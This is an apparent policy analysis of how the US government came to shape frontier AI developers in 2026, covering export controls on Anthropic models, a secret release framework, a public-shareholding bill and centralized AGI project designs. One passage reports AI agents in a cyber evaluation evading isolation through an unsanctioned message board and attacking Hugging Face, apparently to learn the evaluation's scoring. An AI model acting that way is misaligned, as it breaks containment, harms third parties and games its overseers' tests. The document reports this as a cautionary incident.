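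The appeals court said it did not dispute Lin's reading of the other statute, so the two rulings can stand together as law. Their accounts of why the government acted are much harder to reconcile. The majority's point about new versions is correct, but it applies equally to every company that trains safety limits into its models. Anthropic differed from those companies by refusing to sign. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson wrote that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. The industry association CCIA made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

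The Pentagon's supporters think that Lin gave too little weight to its operational problem. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues for the America First Policy Institute that the military faces uncertainty when a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose a different supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon may do, but a weaker reason to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic on work unrelated to the military. The Yale law blog Notice & Comment remarked that the Pentagon had used a rarely invoked security statute when it could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

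On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in November. Michael said in October that the company's return to the Pentagon was not up for discussion.

### Mythos and the order on early access

The government's interest in releases began with an existing model. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, which it withheld from the public because of the model's skill at cyberattacks. The Center for American Progress traces the June executive order to that announcement. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement at the end of June that it had been working with the White House and several departments on the approach for ten weeks, which puts the start in late April.

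Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The full text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes how the voluntary early access is meant to work. Officials develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will qualify. If it will, the developer can give the government early access and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model before everyone else.

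Most of the rest of the order concerns cyber defense. For example, it directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, and agencies to harden their own systems. The threshold depends entirely on cyber capability, so a model that could automate AI research but was poor at hacking would not be covered. This is good evidence that the government was responding to a demonstrated skill, since officials acting on forecasts of automated research would presumably have tested whether models could do that research.

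The order did not formally take any decision away from developers. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, a July newsletter article by hightechir, argues that the order's incentives would take decisions away from them anyway. The test for which models are covered is classified, so a company has to talk to the government to learn whether its model is covered, and being able to offer early access to favored partners is a commercial advantage. The article also describes the opposite outcome, in which nothing forces companies to take part and the framework becomes irrelevant. The Commerce Department made that outcome much less likely ten days after Trump signed the order.

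### Eighteen days under export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company had judged such a model too disruptive for general release less than three months earlier. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but has much stronger safeguards. Mythos 5 went only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Anthropic says that the US government, a British state testing institute and others spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

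On Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export license before any foreign person could use either model. Anthropic had no immediate, reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

The administration says Anthropic ignored a warning. Amazon's researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and obtained information that could help in a cyberattack. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reported this to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that officials then asked Amodei to fix or withdraw the model and that he declined (Wheatley, 2026, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*). Michael later said the controls followed within two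 hours of the refusal. Another senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

Anthropic says officials overreacted to a minor problem. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic argued that the weakness was narrow and that withdrawing models on such grounds would halt nearly all new launches across the industry. As further evidence, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models Anthropic tested, including some from competitors, found the same software flaws that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding.

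In both accounts, officials learned of a real weakness, Anthropic did not think it justified a withdrawal, and the government overruled the company. The accounts differ on how serious the weakness was. Anthropic's tests are detailed, but the company ran them itself and had an interest in a reassuring result. The government has not published its technical case. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing center examined the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong, which suggests that not everyone in the department was alarmed.

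Michael Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* described two other explanations. Some people blamed the controls on Anthropic's sharing a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecom company without White House permission, while others saw them as a continuation of the Pentagon dispute. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* favored the second explanation. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a reported fear that a group linked to China might exploit the weakness, but that rests on anonymous sources. Retaliation can't be ruled out, given what Lin found about the February actions. Still, Amazon's report and Jassy's call came immediately before the letter, so they explain its timing better than the Pentagon dispute, which was already months old.

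Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, although it interrupts harmless coding requests more often. On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The fix took about two weeks, so officials were right that Anthropic could do more. Setting a deadline might have produced the same fix, but officials would have had to accept the risk in the meantime.

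Lutnick wrote that the government had spent those two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. In return for the models' release, according to The Next Web, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security problems, work on standards for later models, and report malicious use to the government. In its own list of commitments, Anthropic also promised officials expanded early access to major models and their safeguards, set up teams to work on government priorities, and offered "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.

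Anthropic sued over the designations but complied with the export controls and negotiated, perhaps because the controls did more damage. The company told the appeals court that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in canceled contracts, but the controls cut off every customer's access to its newest product at once. One of those customers, Legion LegalTech, filed the first lawsuit against the controls. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes the controls' legal basis as shaky because it is unsettled whether using a hosted model counts as an export.

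Rasser objects that the government had no trusted way to check Amazon's claim and no remedy milder than a shutdown, so one technology company's unverified report could remove another's product. He does not assume that the government was wrong about the danger. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest partners, which gave it reasons to want the product to succeed, but it also had a competing AI business. Officials needed an independent test to know how much weight to give Amazon's report.

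### OpenAI's delayed launch and the unpublished framework

OpenAI limited a release without being ordered to. It had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the government had requested it. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. OpenAI had accepted a delay of about twelve days, apparently because of the model's capabilities and certainly knowing what had just happened to Anthropic.

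The executive order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. They reportedly finished in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October 13 article in Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the framework a de facto licensing system. He asks which models it covers, who has been allowed to see it, and whether it stops American companies from sharing models with other governments.

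Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, argues that none of the government's steps created a licensing system, but together they gave the president the power to set the standard a model must meet, decide who gets it early, and decide when the public can have it. OpenAI's behavior supports him. It changed a launch at the government's request and then waited for approval, treating the government as a licensing authority despite the executive order's disclaimer. But Conner's evidence comes from two companies in a single summer, and in both cases the government let the release go ahead within three weeks. It doesn't show that developers need permission to release an ordinary new model.

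Conner worries most about favoritism. Under secret rules, he writes, an administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or delay one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. He doesn't claim that either has happened. He also concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

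Anthropic's position is close to his. In its June statement, the company said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute. The company and the administration therefore disagree more about how the government must decide to stop a release than about whether it may do so.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the September accord

The June episode concerned what people might do with a model, but in July OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation themselves broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. It found that about 700 had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

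On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, so the accord covers current models as well as the superhuman systems that forecasters call superintelligence.

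The evidence that the break-in led to the accord is circumstantial but fairly strong. In August Conner was already citing "rogue model hacking incidents" as a reason for Congress to act. The accord came two months after the break-in and deals with how companies supervise their own systems, which the June order had hardly touched. Trump then announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, in early October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. One of its first acts was to tell developers to report incidents and rogue behavior. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Alarming predictions in the news that September, including Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction, may have added to the political pressure.

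Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, which adopted its charter on October 15 (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Emil Michael, a vice chair, is responsible for relations with the developers and for how they report incidents. The day after the task force's first full meeting, an interviewer asked Michael whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, and he said they were. He cited the June controls on Anthropic as proof that the government would act, and mentioned enforcement by the Justice Department as another tool (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

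Michael's answer changes what the accord means for the companies that signed it. Congress wrote export controls to keep sensitive technology away from foreigners. An official who uses them to punish a developer for not cooperating needs to show only that the developer has been difficult, not that its model is dangerous. Michael's supporters could fairly reply that a voluntary system needs some penalty, and that after the Hugging Face break-in the government could not simply trust companies to supervise themselves. Those points support a penalty for breaking a known rule, but the companies have no published rule to follow.

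The accord set no dates, but the task force and the six companies met on December 3 and agreed on the deadlines below (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
| --- | --- |
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
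| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These commitments are modest and voluntary. Each company hires its own auditor and writes its own standards, and the auditor may start work a month before the standards exist. There is no deadline for finishing the audits. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the whole accord as nonbinding. The commitments could still be useful. An outside auditor can notice problems that managers would rather not report, and once all six companies have auditors, Congress or the task force could quickly give them a common standard.

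### What moved the government

The government responded to things that had already happened. It wrote the June order after Anthropic showed what Mythos could do, imposed the export controls after a report that someone had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and agreed to the September accord after AI agents attacked another company. In the Pentagon dispute, it responded to a supplier's refusal.

Forecasts of automated research had little visible influence on these steps, and the most alarming ones came too late to have caused them. The AI Futures Project shortened its timelines on November 10, and METR reported the 3.6-month doubling time on November 20. By then every major step was already in place except the December deadlines, which only put dates on promises made in September.

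Forecasts had some indirect influence. Officials had heard for two years that AI would soon become dangerous, which probably made them readier to believe Anthropic when it said that Mythos was. Anthropic's decision to withhold the model also reflected its own expectations about where such capabilities would lead. Officials may also have relied on predictions from private briefings that they never mentioned publicly. But the order's cyber-only threshold and the accord's focus on incidents are more consistent with a government reacting to specific problems than with one preparing for superintelligence.

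The speed of the government's response in 2026 weakens one part of the case for early state control, its advocates' fear that the government will notice the danger too late. Once officials had something concrete to react to, they moved from Mythos to an executive order in about two months, and from a reported weakness to a shutdown in about a day. Reacting quickly would help little if the first clear sign of danger were a catastrophe, but the Hugging Face break-in suggests that at least some serious failures will come with a warning.

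### Regulation or soft nationalization

Whether this government direction amounts to soft nationalization depends on how many of a developer's decisions officials now make in practice. The table covers the seven kinds of decision.

| Decision | Who made it at the end of 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Research direction | The companies |
| Training runs | The companies |
| Custody of model weights | The companies |
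| Release | The companies, with a government veto over at least the most cyber-capable models |
| Permitted uses | The companies for civilian customers; the Pentagon increasingly for its own work |
| Compute | The companies, though Anthropic has promised the government a share |
| Distribution of profit | The companies and their investors; talks about public equity stakes had changed nothing yet |

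The government, rather than the companies, now decides whether a model is too dangerous to release. Froman thinks this is settled for uses of a model as well, but that is only partly true, because Anthropic still has its two limits and the Pentagon has had to do without Claude. Officials in these episodes have not told any developer what to research, or to train or stop training a particular model.

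A veto over releases is also normal in other industries. Drug regulators keep medicines off the market until companies prove them safe, yet few people would say that the state controls Pfizer. The American vetoes of 2026 were also short. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by only about 12% in 18 days, so even the longer delay set Anthropic back little technically, though it may have affected sales.

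On that evidence, the year's events amount to improvised regulation rather than soft nationalization, and the regulation is poor. A drug company knows the standard in advance, receives written reasons for a refusal, and can challenge the refusal in court. Anthropic received a letter without details on a Friday evening, under a law that leaves little room for judicial review, and the rules for the next model are in a document that the public can't read.

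Secrecy makes it easier for a regulator to become an owner, and harder for others to notice the change. A government that can block a release for any reason can also ask for something in exchange for allowing it, such as more computing power, a change in what the model tells users, or the removal of a limit on military use. As part of the June settlement, Anthropic offered some computing power for safety testing and research. Michael, who demanded that Anthropic accept all lawful uses, now manages the government's relations with every major developer and regards export controls as a suitable way to discipline them. If he or a successor allowed a release only on the condition that the developer accept the Pentagon's contract terms, the government would be using its veto to command the developer.

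## Public shareholding in AI companies

The US government gained its influence over AI developers in 2026 without owning shares in any of them. That year, people who usually disagree suggested that the public should own part of these companies. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to take half of each, OpenAI reportedly offered up to 5% of itself, and President Trump spoke favorably of a partnership. Shares would be a reasonable way to give the public some of the money from AI. They would do much less to make AI safe, because shareholders rarely decide what a company trains or releases, and a government that profits from AI has a reason not to regulate it.

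### What a shareholder gets

Shares can give their owner dividends, votes, seats on the board and information, but a particular stake may bring only some of these. Directors decide whether to pay a dividend, and fast-growing companies usually spend the money on growth instead. Shareholders elect the directors and vote on rare events such as mergers. Executives, supervised by the directors, decide on training runs and releases without a shareholder vote. A director can see confidential plans and question the executives, while an ordinary shareholder has to rely on published accounts.

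The government's passive stake in Intel brings it little besides money. The government paid $8.9 billion for the stake, using funds it had already awarded to the company: $5.7 billion in unpaid grants for chip factories and $3.2 billion from a defense program. A similar stake in OpenAI would give officials no information about a new model before its release.

CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* calls the number unprecedented. Ehsan (2026) found in *Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies* that no agency publishes an official list of the stakes, so outsiders can't easily check what rights the government has in each company.

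### The Sanders bill

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate on June 18, 2026, as S. 4825. It would impose a one-time tax, which companies would pay in newly issued shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to a public fund, so the existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. Whenever the company later issued shares, including to its staff, it would owe the fund an equal number. A company that paid too little would have to raise the fund's holding to 60%.

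The fund would receive half of every class of share. This matters a great deal at Anthropic, where a buyer of all the Class A shares would not gain control. The company would apparently have to issue the fund duplicates of the founders' Class F share and of the Class T share that elects most of the board. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, points out that the bill would override the board and shareholder votes that companies normally need before issuing new shares.

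Half of the votes is enough to block a proposal but not to pass one, and the bill has no rule for breaking a tie. At a company with one class of shares, the fund would often win because some shareholders don't vote. If only 80% of the other votes were cast, all against the fund, it would still win by 50 to 40. At Anthropic the founders would presumably always use their Class F share, so a deadlock is more likely.

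The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centers, AI chips and other hardware, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. It would cover Nvidia and the large cloud companies as well as the frontier developers. A startup with $199 million in such revenue would have a strong reason not to grow, because its owners would lose half the company once it crossed the threshold.

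A seven-member commission would manage the fund, cast its votes and elect as many directors as its shares allowed. Sanders had promised the public equal representation on each board in his New York Times essay, but the bill doesn't set a number of seats. The president would appoint the commissioners, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party. They would serve five-year terms, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct, although the Supreme Court has grown skeptical of such protections. They could not own AI shares, and they could not work for an AI company for five years after leaving the commission.

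The bill would also make companies separate their AI businesses from their other operations within 90 days. An AI company could not belong to a firm in another line of business, or share directors, loans or joint ventures with one. Google would have to give up Google DeepMind. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders’ AI bill would hand the public half of OpenAI* (2026) notes that the clause would disrupt xAI's merger into SpaceX. Read literally, the clause would also make Amazon and Google give up their shares in Anthropic. Ninety days is very little time for this, given that AT&T took two years to carry out the breakup it agreed to in January 1982.

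BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists one sponsor for the bill and no action since it went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and The Next Web reported that Sanders didn't expect it to. It will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, called the plan "straight up confiscation of property", and shareholders would surely argue in court that such a tax is a taking that requires compensation. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, objected that 50% is too low and that full nationalization is coming anyway.

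### OpenAI's offer and Trump's interest

OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" in April 2026. According to Euronews (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked to meet Sanders around the start of June and told him he supported the principle but not the 50% share. On July 2 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was in early talks about giving the government 5%. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) valued the stake at $42.6 billion, based on the company's $852 billion valuation in March. Under the plan, other leading American developers would also give 5%. The fund would resemble Alaska's, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. The plan would probably need an act of Congress.

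News that OpenAI had proposed giving the US government a stake came while officials were still deciding when the company could release GPT-5.6 broadly. There is no evidence that it offered the stake in exchange for approval, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that the two sides had discussed a donation of 1–5% for more than a year. But such gifts will look suspicious as long as the government can block a release under secret rules.

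Anthropic had not discussed a government stake with the White House, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). The company has supported the general idea of national wealth funds with stakes in AI, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that taxes on AI companies could pay for a basic income. By early December no frontier developer had announced an agreement to hand over shares.

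Trump has been enthusiastic but vague about public shareholding in AI companies. On June 5 he told reporters that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, saying, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Later that month he said a stake would make Americans rich (Hale 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). He ordered work on a national wealth fund in February 2025, but Columbia Gorge News reported in June 2026 that the fund still did not exist.

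By late November Trump was talking about a government stake in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use. *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported on December 1 that White House officials took the idea seriously, but that Trump had not raised it with the company and nobody had disclosed a size or price. *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (Charles, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned against the idea. Money would be an obstacle because, if Nvidia is worth about $5 trillion, a 5% stake would cost $250 billion, and the government has no unpaid factory grants to Nvidia that it could convert into shares.

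### What the public would receive

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office promises a first payment of more than $1,000 to everyone in America in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The arithmetic is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 342 million residents. The table applies the same 5% payout to smaller stakes. Its third row assumes that the companies are worth $14 trillion altogether, which makes a half-share worth $7 trillion.

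| Public stake | Value of the stake | Annual payout at 5% | Per resident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | about $6 |
| 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic | $91 billion | $4.5 billion | about $13 |
| 5% of every company the bill covers | $700 billion | $35 billion | about $100 |
| 50% of every company the bill covers | $7 trillion | $350 billion | about $1,020 |

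The second row uses a recent $965 billion valuation of Anthropic, reported by the Associated Press (2026). Half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic would together be worth about $909 billion, or 13% of the fund. Most of the fund's money would therefore have to come from companies that make chips, run data centers or own other AI businesses.

The source of the cash is less clear. The fund would own half of each company, so the companies would have to pay their shareholders $700 billion a year in dividends for the fund to receive $350 billion. Developers that are losing money can't contribute. The commission could sell shares instead, but selling 5% of its holding every year would reduce its stake from half to less than 39% in five years, and it would lose its power to block decisions. The bill authorizes Congress to spend up to 5% of the fund's average value each year, less running costs, but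 Congress would still have to vote for the money, so a payment isn't guaranteed.

Sanders told the Associated Press that the public would lose nothing even if the AI bubble burst. That is true in that the government would have paid nothing for the shares. But if the companies lost half their value, the payment would drop to about $510, perhaps just when many people had come to rely on it. The bill forbids using the fund to rescue a failing AI company, although Congress could still pay for a rescue with other money.

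### Whether votes would make AI safer

Sanders wants the American people to be able to "slow it down", and his bill would partly allow that. If the fund elected half of a developer's directors, those directors could block a large data-center lease or a new sale of shares, and without money and computing power the company could not train much bigger models. They would also see its research plans, which would be a real gain in oversight because American officials in 2026 left research direction and training runs entirely to the companies.

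Holding half the board seats would be little help in an emergency, though. An evenly split board could not order the withdrawal of a dangerous model, so executives would carry on under their existing authority. The commission could not replace the directors quickly either, because Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, requires at least ten days' notice of a shareholder meeting. The Commerce Department, by contrast, took Fable 5 off the market within a day without owning any shares. OpenAI's 5% would be too small to block anything by itself, even if the shares carried votes.

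A more serious problem is that the bill would bar the commission from voting in a way that coordinates the competitive conduct of rival companies. This is sensible on its face, since an owner of half the industry could otherwise fix prices. But a developer that wants to slow down for safety needs its competitors to slow down too. If the commission voted for the same six-month pause at OpenAI and Anthropic, it would be coordinating how they compete, and the bill makes no exception for safety. Congress could add one, but directly requiring every developer to pause would be simpler.

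### An owner that is also the regulator

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders think public ownership could make the government serve the companies, because a government with a large stake gains whenever the companies become more valuable. It therefore has reasons to drop regulations, hold back competitors and encourage people to use AI where it doesn't belong. If Nvidia doubled in value from $5 trillion, the fund's stake in it would double too, so the fund's managers would support chip sales at home and abroad as eagerly as any private investor. Schneier and Sanders suspect that AI billionaires are open to the plan because they expect to get back more in favorable policies than they give up in shares. The Cato Institute (2026) adds that procurement officials may favor companies in which the government has an interest.

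The larger the public's stake in AI companies, the greater the temptation for politicians to oppose safety rules that would lower its value. Suppose a rule would lower the value of AI companies by 10%. With the Sanders fund, the public would lose $700 billion in share value and about $100 per person in yearly payments. If the public instead owned 5% of OpenAI, each person would lose about 60 cents a year, and few politicians would oppose the rule over that amount. Voters notice larger sums. Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of the state's oil dividend in 2016, and two years later Mike Dunleavy won the office after promising to restore it.

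A government can face this conflict without owning shares. In August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the United States 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licenses. Officials who were supposed to judge whether those sales endangered national security now had a financial reason to approve them.

Nathan Sanders and Schneier's evidence from Norway is weaker. They point out that the country's wealth fund has not made the oil companies it invests in any greener. But the fund is not allowed to hold more than 10% of a company's voting shares, so it could hardly have forced them to change. Equinor is a better example for their argument, because the Norwegian state owns two-thirds of it and it is still mainly an oil and gas company.

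Supporters can point to safeguards in the bill. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but would not have to maximize profit. The fund's directors could put those goals ahead of the company's financial interests, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. Managers of public pension funds, another of Nathan Sanders and Schneier's examples, lack this freedom because they are legally required to earn returns. The commission would also publish its votes every quarter. These are good protections against a commission that cares only about money, but they don't bind Congress or the president, who make the regulations and would have to answer to voters for smaller checks.

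Nathan Sanders and Schneier would rather raise money through taxes, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed levy on data centers' energy use, and influence the industry through publicly run models like Switzerland's Apertus. Taxes still leave some conflict of interest, since a 21% tax on profits gives the Treasury roughly the same financial interest in a company as a 21% nonvoting stake. But ordinary tax revenue comes from the whole economy, so the government depends less on any one industry, and no citizen receives a yearly check that shrinks when regulators act. Schneier and Sanders can also support nationalizing bankrupt developers without contradicting themselves, because a public laboratory has no share price to protect.

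### Forecasts of wealth and forecasts of danger

All these plans are worth most if AI companies become enormously profitable. Senator Sanders also expects AI to put many people out of work, but a payment of $1,020 would not replace anyone's wages. To pay every resident $12,000 a year at the same 5% rate, the fund would need about $82 trillion, nearly twelve times its estimated starting value. Sanders's office expects the payments to cover much more as the companies grow, so this part of the case relies on very optimistic forecasts of their profits. His moral argument, that the public deserves a share because AI models draw on humanity's collective knowledge, does not depend on how much the companies are worth.

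Forecasts of dangerous capabilities play a much smaller part. Sanders's essay mentions once that AI might come to act independently, with catastrophic consequences. The bill's ten findings mention safe development only in passing and don't mention cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control. The bill's revenue threshold would also exempt a developer with a dangerous model but few customers. OpenAI's proposal is about sharing economic growth, and Trump's remarks were mostly about making Americans richer.

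AI could become very dangerous without becoming very profitable. If competition kept prices low even during rapid progress, the public would earn very little from owning half of the industry and would still need a regulator able to stop a release.

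## A single government-led development project

Public shareholding would leave OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors racing one another. A government-led project would end that race within one country by moving its most advanced AI development into a single state-directed program. The United States has no such program, though several people have proposed designs for one. A well-run project would probably protect model weights from all but the most capable attackers, and it could create more time for safety work. But officials who set it up to beat China would be tempted to use that time to speed up development instead, and a very small group would control the country's only source of the most powerful AI.

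### What the government would have to assemble

Most designs aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. The project would need more computing power than any one developer has, and new data centers take years to build, so it would have to take over chips and leases that the developers already use. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the Defense Production Act might allow this. If the president used the act to direct enough computing power to the project, nobody else could train a frontier model, which would in effect ban rival projects without nationalizing any company. She warns that this use of the act is contested.

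The project would also need the developers' weights, code and research records. Companies build their models differently, so engineers could not simply add Claude's weights to those of an OpenAI model. They would have to choose one model as a base and borrow the best training methods from the others. That would take researchers who understand those methods, and the project could not force them to join.

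*America's Superintelligence Project*, which the consultancy Gladstone AI wrote after a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists, gives the most detail on where to build. It recommends putting new data centers far from cities, because spies would have fewer places to hide listening equipment there. The main cluster would have to be in one region, because the intelligence specialists Gladstone consulted thought the links between distant campuses would be too easy to attack. The cluster would also use too much electricity to keep secret.

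Someone then has to decide who may give the models orders. Gladstone starts from the chain of command for nuclear weapons, but notes that the operators of a nuclear weapon choose little more than where to aim and whether to launch, whereas a person can ask an AI model for almost anything. It therefore suggests that nobody should use a model alone once tests show that the model is highly persuasive. Major training decisions would need approval from separate leaders responsible for strategy, security and control of the AI.

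The project alone would decide whether and how to release its models. It could keep its best model for the government, sell a weaker one to the public, or let private companies sell access. Without competitors, it would have little commercial reason to release anything quickly.

### Three proposals

The best-known call for a national project came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission requested a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, as quoted by Hastings-Woodhouse. Despite the name, it asked for multiyear government contracts with AI, cloud and data-center companies, and for top priority in obtaining supplies. Aschenbrenner had predicted something similar five months earlier.

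Gladstone also wants the United States to stay ahead, but it doubts that the government could run the project day to day. Most of the energy, defense and national security specialists it interviewed, including some inside the government, shared that doubt. Under its plan, private developers would do the technical work while the Department of Energy supervised. The government would also struggle to pay for everything. Gladstone expected the largest cloud companies to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, nearly a fifth of the federal discretionary budget. Investors would therefore keep funding the models and earn returns from any that the project could sell securely, while taxpayers would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling AI.

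The most aggressive part of Gladstone's plan is a counterintelligence team that would act against rival countries' projects from the first day. Gladstone argues that defenses alone can't protect the project. It also rejects cooperation that depends on trusting China, although it wants the project to develop technology that could verify an agreement later.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. The partnership would begin with a pilot, expand if the pilot went well, later absorb the remaining frontier projects, and then seek agreements with adversaries. Countries and companies would join to get advanced AI chips. Belfield expects such a partnership to be more legitimate and less threatening than a project belonging to one country or company.

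Belfield's plan assumes that the best models will keep needing more computing power. He estimates that a frontier training run in 2030 could use tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. Few could afford that alone, so countries and companies would have good reason to join the partnership. If better algorithms let a small team train a comparable model, neither the partnership nor a national project could control the frontier by controlling chips.

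The pilot is the most useful feature of the allied plan because it would let officials find out whether researchers would work at a secure site, and whether the partners could agree on a training run, before closing down any alternative. Its disadvantage is the time it takes. Belfield expects institutions like this to need years or decades, but the project would have only months if the forecasters who expect automated AI research in 2027 are right.

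### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a centralized US AI project less dangerous if it happens, but takes no position on whether the United States should centralize AI development. She announces four high-level priorities but names only three: assessing how difficult alignment is, keeping the option of abandoning the race, and planning from the start for what happens after AGI arrives. She also recommends seven safety features.

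- Information escalation. Technical teams report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever they scale up computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed ability. Staff can also dissent anonymously through a representative.
- Pause protocols. Any member of the technical staff can stop a training run at once, and longer pauses need more senior approval. The president can order a halt too.
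- Board oversight. Congress gives a civilian board of technical experts the power to approve or forbid large training runs and risky uses of models inside the project.
- Audit and risk monitoring. One team examines the project's safety practices, and another estimates the probability of a catastrophe at each stage.
- A geopolitics division. It tracks other countries' progress and plans for crises such as a threat of war, stolen weights or an attempted coup from inside the project.
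- A verification project. A national laboratory develops ways to check whether countries are obeying an agreement to limit AI, including controls built into chips.
- A plan for automated research. The board limits how much authority AI researchers receive and how much they may speed up the work.

The board would use its powers at fixed checkpoints: before and after the main training run, before anyone uses the model inside the project, and before the model gets access to new systems or data. At each checkpoint, the technical team would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. Work could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. This approach is based on nuclear regulation, under which a reactor's designers must show that they expect a large-scale core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

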